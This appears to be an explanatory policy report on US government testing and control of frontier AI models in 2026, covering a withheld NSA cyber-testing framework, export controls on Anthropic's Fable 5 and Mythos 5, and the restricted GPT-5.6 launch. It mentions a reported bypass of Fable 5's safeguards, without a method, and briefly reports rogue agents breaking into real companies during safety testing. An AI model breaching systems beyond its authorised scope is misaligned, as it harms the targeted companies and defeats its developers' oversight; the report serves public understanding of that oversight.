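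The government sent its refusal in a letter of 30 October, with an index describing each record. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. The table is based on Bot Mutiny's account of the index.

| What Protect Democracy asked for | What the index lists | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the framework | One seven-page document, dated 31 July 2026 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber information; privileged advice and deliberation |
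| Terms for companies that join the clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE | Nothing under that description | None given |
| Documents that identify the trusted partners | 28 messages to AI developers, 46 pages, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security; the same 2015 law; confidential business information |
| The legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse | One seven-page draft executive order, dated 24 May 2026 | Privileged advice and deliberation |

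Although it only lists withheld material, this is the most informative official document about the framework so far. The dates of the 28 messages show that officials were clearing trusted partners about five weeks before they finished the framework, in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 under government limits. Either the NSA had set its threshold well before the deadline, or officials were using the concept of a covered model before they had defined it.

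The government's reason for withholding the messages also shows roughly how the joint choice of partners works. The government told Protect Democracy that the partners are derived from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. It seems that developers put forward their customers and officials clear them. This is quick, and developers presumably know which customers can use a powerful model safely. But a rural hospital or small utility that has no contract with a frontier developer may never get onto a list, even though the order gives such organisations as examples.

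The government's use of the national security exemption is harder to reconcile with earlier reporting. In August, Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. The exemption applies only to properly classified information. Perhaps parts of the seven-page framework were classified all along, or officials classified them later, or the August account was wrong. A judge could examine the document and decide whether the exemption applies, but on 6 November Bot Mutiny reported finding no court ruling in the documents it reviewed. The government had still not published the framework in early November.

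### Which companies and models have gone through it

There is no public list of participants. Commenting on a draft or going to a meeting doesn't commit a company to submit its models, so attendance on 4 August shows only who was interested. The withheld messages are better evidence of participation, because their recipients were AI developers with customers cleared for early access to a covered model. The recipients are described as "labs", which suggests there was more than one, though the index doesn't identify them.

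The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted it for government review, according to CBS News. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't establish how long officials had the model, whether the NSA designated it as covered, what the tests found, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

The release of OpenAI's Astra is consistent with the model having gone through the whole process as a covered model, but doesn't prove that it did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety policy, and OpenAI began releasing it to selected organisations two days later. If the NSA's threshold is reasonable, a model that its own developer rates this highly should be above it. The first release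 came 34 days after the date on the framework, which left just enough time for a full 30-day review under the finished rules. Officials were still sending developers the names of cleared partners on 17 September, two weeks into the rollout. However, OpenAI has its own reasons for staging the release of a model with such capabilities, and it also has a separate testing agreement with CAISI.

The public record described here gives little evidence of whether federal testers saw the other two major releases of the period. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model* (2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Both companies had commented on the draft framework and both have agreements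 with CAISI, so it would be a little surprising if no federal tester had seen either model, but this is a guess about likely behaviour. Argon's restricted launch resembles a trusted-partner stage, but a company might also restrict access because it is short of computing power or wants to watch for problems. The 28 messages can't show which explanation is right while the names of the models in them are secret.

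### What a cyber threshold misses

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework's tests as tests of offensive cyber capability. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. Such a model may be unlikely, since general-purpose models tend to improve at many technical subjects together. But a developer can hold back training data on one subject or strengthen the model in another, so a cyber score is at best a rough proxy for other capabilities. CAISI tests for biological and chemical dangers under its own agreements, but if it found a serious biological risk in a model below the threshold, section 3 would not give that finding any effect on the model's release.

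Cyber capability has advantages as a place to start. Testers can check automatically whether a model has broken into a practice system, but nobody can safely check a recipe for a pathogen by making it. Defenders can also use early access to a hacking model to patch their software, whereas hospitals have no equivalent fix for a new pathogen that they could put in place within a month.

A capability score also leaves out propensity, which is what a model tends to do without being asked. Two models might be equally good at breaking into a network, but only one might do it without being told to. This difference already mattered when the framework came out. Stanciuc noted that the White House finished the framework weeks after rogue agents broke into real companies, and Nolan counted Meta as the third major developer, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to disclose a breach of this kind during safety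 testing.

Those breaches happened before or apart from any release to customers. A review window that ends when trusted partners get the model can do little about harm that occurs while the developer is still testing it. The order lets a company consult the government about a model under development, but it sets no conditions for how the company should isolate the model in the meantime.

Thirty days may also be too short. The Congressional Research Service listed insufficient review time among the ways the voluntary design could leave gaps. The NSA would have to set the model up in a secure environment, run long tasks many times and work out whether a failure reflects the model's limits or the testers' poor use of it. If a better way of prompting the model turns up on day 40, the partners may already have the model, and the order has no procedure for reopening the review.

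### The NSA's two interests

The NSA protects government systems and also breaks into foreign ones. Its staff know what real operations require, so it is well qualified to judge whether a model is dangerous. Its offensive work also means it may want the capabilities it is supposed to be wary of. Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, tells national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their professionals.

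Semafor's columnist thought the framework's real use was to give the government a head start on what is coming, which could be valuable for both offensive and defensive cyber work. That is a legitimate aim, but a developer that hands over a model for a safety review would presumably want to know whether the NSA can use it in operations during the 30 days. The order makes access subject to requirements on "use", but the terms that would answer this question are in the classified part of the framework.

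The Federation of American Scientists has a different objection to the NSA's double role, which is that no one with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch the agency's mistakes. The order requires the director to consult other officials, but they belong to the same administration, and he doesn't have to follow their advice. If the benchmark relied too heavily on one kind of task, such as finding flaws in web applications, a model that was weak at that task but excellent at attacking industrial control systems might escape designation. The office that wrote the benchmark would have little reason to suspect a problem.

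### A proposal for independent assessors

In October 2026 Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed two changes that would keep the order's goals unchanged. One is to bring in federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These are non-profit research organisations that work for government sponsors under long-term contracts. She suggests a national security centre at MITRE, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

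They are attractive mainly because they already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and have done AI and cybersecurity work for the agencies involved. Their sponsorship agreements also restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Officials would still make the final decision. Liu bases this division of labour on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a product and the government decides whether to authorise it.

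The centres would be independent of developers but much less independent of the government. Liu proposes that the Department of Defense designate them, and the NSA is part of that department. A centre that relies on defence contracts might hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark is bad. The centres could still catch technical errors, the problem Liu starts with, and a written disagreement from MITRE would be harder to ignore than an objection from a competing company. I don't think the centres would do much about political pressure or the NSA's interest in using the models.

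Liu accepts that another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have the staff, facilities and contracts. She gives no figures. The schedule would be tight if the assessor had to examine each model within the existing 30-day window. A ten-day outside assessment would take up a third of it, and the NSA would still need time to read the result. The centres could save time by working alongside the NSA's testers, or by checking the benchmark and threshold once, before any particular model arrives. Checking the benchmark in advance would address much of the objection with almost no delay to releases, although it wouldn't catch mistakes in how officials apply it later.

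Under the other change, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on an organisation's function, meaning roughly what it does and why early access would help it protect others. An operator of a regional power grid could then see that it qualified and apply, whether or not it was already a developer's customer. This looks to me like the easier reform, because publishing eligibility criteria doesn't reveal a benchmark task, a weakness in a model or the name of any partner.

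It would also reduce the temptation for officials to use early access to reward friends or punish critics. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is worth money, because a company that gets it months before a rival can fix its own products first. Under the current design, officials choose partners without published criteria, so they can show favoritism, and people may suspect them of it even when they haven't. Allen raises this concern for Protect Democracy, citing the administration's past retaliation against AI companies. There is no public evidence that anyone has chosen a trusted partner for such reasons, but evidence would be hard to find while both the criteria and the names are withheld.

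### The case for secrecy and a modest start

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. The benchmark tasks have to stay private for the same reason as DualChem's data. If a threshold were published, foreign governments might learn what level of capability American officials fear, and a developer might be tempted to tune a model to score just below it. A list of trusted partners would show attackers which companies had a powerful model before its release, and perhaps which ones lacked it. Developers also have a fair reason to keep their customer lists from competitors.

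None of these reasons obviously covers the procedure. An attacker would gain almost nothing if the public knew how a company applies, how long a typical review takes, who resolves disagreements and what officials may do with a model in their possession. The framework is only seven pages long, so it probably consists mostly of such procedural details, with the technical detail in separate classified documents. If so, the government could black out a few sentences and release the rest. It has told Protect Democracy that nothing can reasonably be separated out, a strong claim about a document it has already gone over with companies.

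Semafor's columnist gives a more relaxed defence. He concedes that nobody uses secret methods to approve medicines or test cars, but he thinks critics overestimate what is being hidden, because the science of testing is too young for there to be much to hide. He compares AI to aviation in the 1920s, when flying was possible but often deadly, and air travel became safe only after decades of accidents, engineering and regulation. He therefore considers it a mistake to expect the government to certify a model as safe in 2026, and thinks it sensible to start with something small and learn from it.

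I find this a persuasive argument for modest rules, but not a very persuasive one for keeping them secret. Aviation became safer partly because investigators published what went wrong and others learned from it. The argument also fits badly with the government's position in court. If the framework contains little of substance, it's hard to see how releasing it could cause "grave damage to national security", the phrase in the letter of 30 October.

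The case for keeping participation voluntary at first is stronger. The agencies produced a framework in 60 days, and Congress could hardly have passed a statute that quickly. A bad threshold also does less damage in a voluntary scheme than in one that blocks products from sale. Companies may also tell officials more about a model's weaknesses when they aren't applying for permission. Allen objects that the administration set up the process without legislation or any legal authority. But the government needs very little authority to accept a model that a company freely offers, so the strength of his objection depends largely on how free companies are to refuse.

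The Mondaq analysis suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The order's general provisions make this more plausible, since they preserve agencies' existing legal powers. The clause against licensing limits only what officials can do under section 3, so it doesn't stop the Commerce Department from using export controls against a developer, as the department did with Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

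## The export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two versions of the same Anthropic model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against misuse, particularly in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to a much smaller group. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign access to both versions, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone in response. According to the National Law Review (2026), this was the first known case of the US using export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

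### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic gave the government a preview of Fable 5 and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The firm says the preview came shortly after Trump signed the executive order on 2 June. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, so this preview could have lasted a week at most, though CAISI may have had access earlier under its own agreement. Officials had not yet finished the framework for such reviews.

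The day after the release, a well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated Fable 5's safeguards, as Stanciuc reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026). An American company also told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It isn't clear whether the two methods were the same.

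At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Non-compliance would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company disabled both models worldwide that evening.

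Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. In the text quoted by Tech Policy Press, he let organisations listed in an annex use Mythos 5 without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic said these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure in the United States. Mythos 5 therefore came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. This is understandable because officials could check a short list of organisations, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5, and its safety depended on the safeguards in dispute.

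On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

### How an export rule reached people inside the United States

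The Bureau of Industry and Security bases its export controls on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. The controls cover physical goods, software and some kinds of technical knowledge. A company can export knowledge without sending anything abroad. If an American chip designer shows a restricted design to a Chinese engineer in its California office, the regulations treat this as an export to China, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

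Lutnick applied the same idea to the use of a model. The regulations define a foreign national as anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A French student in Boston and an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa in Seattle would need to be covered by a licence, just like users in Paris or Delhi.

The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the bureau privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a specified activity. It takes effect immediately, without the usual draft rule and public comment period. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop semiconductor exports to particular Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic was much broader, covering every foreign person worldwide.

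Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality. An email address or credit card doesn't show someone's citizenship, and hundreds of employees may share one business account. Blocking connections from abroad would have been easier, but foreign nationals in the United States would still have had access. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply under threat of criminal penalties, and turning off both models was probably the only response that clearly met the letter's terms.

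Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One is a section of the 2018 act that lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this section. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

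### The legal doubts

The hardest problem for the government is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown notes that three of the bureau's advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export when no technology or source code was transferred. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June.

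The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to let the bureau control foreigners' remote access to restricted technology. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that legislators thought the bureau lacked this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

The government could reply that heavy use of a model may transfer some of its technology through distillation, in which people ask a model a huge number of questions and use the answers to train their own. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds this reply weak. The regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards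 from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make object code an export, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with Fable 5 one.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests another argument the government could make, that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use restricted items, such as certain tools for cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review replies that Commerce restricted the models themselves and didn't identify any answers or restricted items. Even on Rozenshtein's theory, Commerce would have to justify blocking millions of harmless answers to stop a few dangerous ones, and its case would depend on how well Anthropic's filters worked.

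The letter's scope also fits poorly with its stated grounds. A fear of Russian military intelligence might justify requiring a licence for users in Russia, or for users whom officials suspect of working for it, but it is a much weaker reason to require one for a hospital in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for a worldwide restriction on that basis.

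On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). One was whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before the department controls an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He was describing "is informed" letters in general. His answer may be adequate for the military-intelligence regulation, but it isn't obviously adequate for the 2018 act's section on emerging technologies, which has its own process.

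Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible", and the Harvard essay describes it as novel and uncertain, but in both accounts the case for control is strongest for the weights, which are the technology itself. That case would cover Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, but not ordinary customers. Rozenshtein pointed out that barring those employees could remove some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted them from the order for Mythos 5, giving up the part with the strongest legal basis before the part with the weakest.

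No court had ruled on these questions by the time he withdrew the controls. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory powers. A judge may see little reason to decide the case now that the order is gone. If so, the next company to get such a letter would face the same uncertainty.

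*Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column from the Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies), is mostly about the danger that a legal order may still be bad policy. William Reinsch, who wrote the column and once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, leaves the details of the dispute to a companion analysis by Koren, Kurland and Mehta, *The Department of Commerce Restricted Access to Anthropic’s Latest Models*. He argues that weak controls let rivals obtain dangerous technology, but strict ones cost American companies the revenue they need for their next products and encourage buyers to develop alternatives. He thinks this happened with night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption. He doesn't claim to know the right level of control for AI models, and concludes that the United States would do better to innovate faster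 than to try to hold others back.

### Two accounts of the same weakness

In laying out the government's case, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable 5's safeguards. News reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. By Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the controls as a last resort. He described the danger as a working cyber-weapon capability.

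A senior official used similar language in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* and claimed that Anthropic's response had damaged the government's trust in it. According to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, Lutnick's letter, which Reuters obtained, focused on his fear that military-intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models.

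Anthropic agreed that someone had found a bypass but described the method as narrow and the vulnerabilities it exposed as minor. According to Rozenshtein's summary, the company also maintained that the government had known of these vulnerabilities before the release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, shared them. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". It thought the June order failed that standard.

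Anthropic's position was consistent with an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, from earlier that month. He had argued that the government should have the power to block a frontier model after a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks, and had asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Some outside evidence supports Anthropic. Ma (2026) reported in Fortune that the chief executive of a cybersecurity company had seen the findings and thought the research wasn't geared towards offensive purposes. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a researcher with defensive aims can still find a method that an attacker could use. The researchers' aims matter less than how much the bypass would help an attacker beyond what other public models already offer.

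Officials could test this fairly directly by trying the same tasks on Fable 5 and its main competitors. The four House members asked whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard and requested any results. If GPT-5.5 did as well as Fable 5, that would be strong evidence that the order singled out one company for a common problem, though it wouldn't show that Fable 5 was safe. If Fable 5 did much better, the government's alarm would be easier to understand. Neither side has published enough evidence for outsiders to judge.

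Anthropic already had enemies in the administration. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Just Security noted that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models, and that this led some people to suspect deliberate targeting. But later that month the government also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6, which makes it less likely that hostility to Anthropic explains the whole episode.

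### What testing before launch had settled

The preview gave officials a chance to learn what the model could do and suggest mitigations. It was not permission to release the model, and it did not stop a different part of the same department from acting against the company three days after launch.

It is unclear whether anyone in government objected before 9 June. The detailed accounts of the dispute don't describe an objection at that stage, and Sacks's version starts with the bypass. But this is weak evidence that officials were satisfied, since they may have had too little time or raised concerns in private. On 18 June the House members were still asking when the government had first told Anthropic about its concerns, and whether it had asked the company to pause or fix the model before sending the letter.

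A new bypass can also appear after good testing. Testers have a few days and a limited number of attempts, while anyone on the internet can attack a released model, and attackers need to succeed only once. A pre-deployment test can show that known methods mostly fail, or that a model's capabilities would be dangerous if its safeguards failed, but it can't show that no one will find a new method after release. Officials who want to rely on testing therefore have to decide in advance how to respond when someone breaks a safeguard, and in June 2026 they had no public procedure for this.

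Kessler's testimony leaves it unclear how much the government's own testing contributed to the order. Asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that work was done elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. Yet Transformer had reported that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Both claims could be true if officials got their view of the model's capabilities from CAISI and their view of the bypass from Amazon. Kessler's answer also doesn't establish that CAISI's assessment supported the order.

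Kessler told the same hearing that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June executive order. Anthropic is a strange example for that warning because, by HSF Kramer's account, it had followed the path, as far as the path existed, by showing the government its model early and cooperating on mitigations. The law firm asks how voluntary the review process can be after the export-control order that followed. Officials face an equally awkward question about what a company gains by taking part if cooperation before launch gives it no assurance afterwards.

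### What Anthropic promised

Commerce lifted the controls in exchange for security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. DW, relaying Reuters' account of Lutnick's letter, reported that Anthropic agreed to proactively detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. These commitments are so general that they could describe anything from a new monitoring system to work Anthropic was already doing.

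The technical side is even less clear. On the day of the withdrawal, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that nobody outside knew what changes Anthropic had made to satisfy Commerce, particularly on access by foreign nationals. The department had required a licence for every foreign user on 12 June, then dropped the requirement on 30 June. Perhaps Anthropic closed the bypass, new tests changed officials' view of the risk, or officials decided that the order was doing more harm than good. These explanations would have very different implications for the next developer, but the public can't tell which applies.

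Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Opus 4.8, according to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026). This looks like a side effect of stricter safeguards, since finding an ordinary bug takes some of the same skills as finding a flaw to exploit. Reinsch had predicted that extra safeguards and testing would probably end the dispute, but warned that no such fix is permanent. If he is right, officials will eventually have to decide again how serious a new bypass is.

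Lutnick wrote on X that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The administration had ruled out mandatory licensing under its own testing scheme four weeks earlier, yet for 18 days Anthropic needed the government's approval to sell its best model to most of the world. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a comment from the British foreign-policy institute, argued that this volatility undercuts safety and governance worldwide.

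### Customers during the shutdown

The shutdown affected American customers as severely as foreign ones. Anthropic's older models still worked, so a company that used Fable 5 through a chat window could switch to Opus 4.8 and accept weaker results. Switching was harder for companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software. The National Law Review advised them to look for every tool that might send requests to the model, including automated agents and services from other suppliers. Some companies may not have known they were using Fable 5, because their systems automatically adopted Anthropic's latest model.

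Some individual users lost work in progress. In Ynetnews' *US move to restrict Anthropic models turns AI race into geopolitical test*, a scientist said she had made progress in a day and a half with the model that would otherwise have taken much longer, and that colleagues had reported similar experiences. She understood the need for caution but objected to losing the tool without warning or any timetable for its return. This is one enthusiastic user's account, and there doesn't seem to be a reliable public estimate of the total losses from the shutdown.

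The damage to confidence may have mattered more than the lost days. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, expected customers to conclude that the government might also cut off future models from OpenAI and Google. Businesses already hesitated to commit to one developer in case a rival released something better, and the order gave them another reason to spread their work across several.

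### The Pentagon's separate case against Anthropic

The export order came during a longer dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. That September, the department insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic later said in a court filing that it had agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

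The two sides failed to agree, and on 4 March 2026 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in two notices, as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* explains. The designation stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but doesn't ban it from the rest of the federal government. Because the notices rested on different laws, Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, and it got opposite results.

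In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and considering the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform national-security tasks (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law applies to what a supplier does, regardless of why.

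The appeals court delayed the effect of its ruling, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, if necessary before the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later the court still hadn't decided. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

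Neither lawsuit is about the export controls, and the San Francisco judge's finding that the Pentagon retaliated doesn't prove that Commerce had the same motive. The departments' complaints were also nearly opposite. The Pentagon objected that Anthropic restricted Claude too much, while Commerce feared that the restrictions on Fable 5 were too easy to bypass. A government can reasonably want a model that follows its own soldiers' instructions and refuses those of foreign spies, but Anthropic had to satisfy both departments at once.

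## The government-limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI was about to release its new flagship, GPT-5.6, a family of three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released all three to only about 20 companies. In its launch post, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it attributed the limit to a request from the US government. It opened the models to the public thirteen days later, on 9 July.

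According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Officials had acted on Fable 5 three days after its release.

### Who asked for the limit

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already been previewing the model to officials for about a month, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met with the White House in early June.

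On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told employees that the launch would begin with a small group of partners, and he sent them a memo about it the next day. Most of what outsiders know about the request comes from The Information's report on that session and memo. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* summarises the report. By this account, the limit came out of talks with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A source named the same two offices to Axios.

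The Information reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman after OpenAI had shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials, and warned the company not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off. Axios's source gave a milder account, in which Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. In both accounts, agreement from the White House offices wasn't enough. Altman had good reason to take the call seriously, because officials had reportedly raised no objection to Anthropic's release plans for Fable 5 either.

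OpenAI has publicly confirmed only some of this.

| Claim | Who reported it | What OpenAI has said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| The government asked for a limited launch | The Information, Axios | Confirmed in the launch post |
| The request came from two White House offices | The Information, Axios (one source) | The launch post refers only to "the U.S. government" |
| Officials approved each customer | The Information (from Altman's memo), Axios | The launch post refers to names "shared with the government"; Altman objected on X to officials "picking the customers" |
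| Lutnick wanted more agencies to agree first | The Information, Axios (one source) | The launch post doesn't mention it |

The two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement on the middle rows is weaker support than it looks.

### Neither an order nor the finished framework

There is no sign that OpenAI received anything like Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. In theory, the company could have ignored the request and released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June.

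In practice this would have been very risky two weeks after Commerce had forced a competitor's best model off the market. OpenAI also had money at stake beyond the launch. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. A company in that position presumably wants to avoid a fight with the government, though nobody has reported that this was why OpenAI agreed.

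The request wasn't an application of the June executive order either, although it resembled one. The agencies were still five weeks from finishing the order's testing framework. The order's 30-day review window comes before trusted partners receive a model, but the government did some of its testing of GPT-5.6 while partners were already using it. The reports on GPT-5.6 mention the White House, Commerce, the Treasury and CAISI, but not the NSA, which has the central role under the order.

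OpenAI saw the arrangement as a stopgap until the framework was ready, but officials may already have been trying out part of the framework. The government withheld messages about cleared partners from Protect Democracy, the earliest of which is dated 25 June, the day of Altman's memo. That message may concern the clearance of GPT-5.6's first customers, or it may concern Anthropic, since Lutnick let a list of organisations back onto Mythos 5 the following day.

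### What "customer by customer" meant

Altman told staff in a memo, quoted in IBTimes UK's *GPT-5.6 Rollout Delayed*, that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". OpenAI's launch post the next day was more cautious, describing partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". A company that needs approval has to drop any customer officials reject, which it doesn't have to do if it is only sharing a list with them.

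The memo is probably the more reliable account. According to Axios, OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected that the government would have to approve each customer or that the launch would be limited to around 20 customers. Altman also complained on X, which he would have had little reason to do if officials had merely received a list.

"Picking the customers" may still overstate officials' role. If they cleared GPT-5.6's partners the way they later described to Protect Democracy, OpenAI proposed names from its own customer list and officials could veto them. Neither the criteria nor the number of companies officials turned down, if any, is public.

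OpenAI did not name the partners, who could use the models through its programming interface and its coding tool, Codex. ChatGPT users had to wait. The Stack relayed a Bloomberg report that the 20 partners had access through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models.

Some outsiders had used GPT-5.6 before these companies did. On the day of the public release, the head of a small AI company wrote that he had been testing it for months. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes another tester, Theo Browne of T3 Chat, who wrote about how badly he had missed the model "when we lost access". He may have lost access because his test period ended. But if the approval process cut off existing testers, the government was taking back access that OpenAI had already judged safe to give.

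OpenAI hoped to add more companies in the week after the launch. According to The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (2026), it widened the preview globally on the night of 7 July, two days before the broad release. Altman had told staff to expect that release a "couple of weeks later", and it came exactly two weeks after his memo.

### Why officials wanted more time

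The administration's reasons are mostly known secondhand. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure that companies with models this powerful had adequate safeguards. The source denied that the administration was suddenly becoming more heavy-handed. Fortune (2026) interpreted the aim as keeping advanced hacking abilities from criminals and hostile states. The White House commented to The Information only in general terms, about working with developers on shared approaches.

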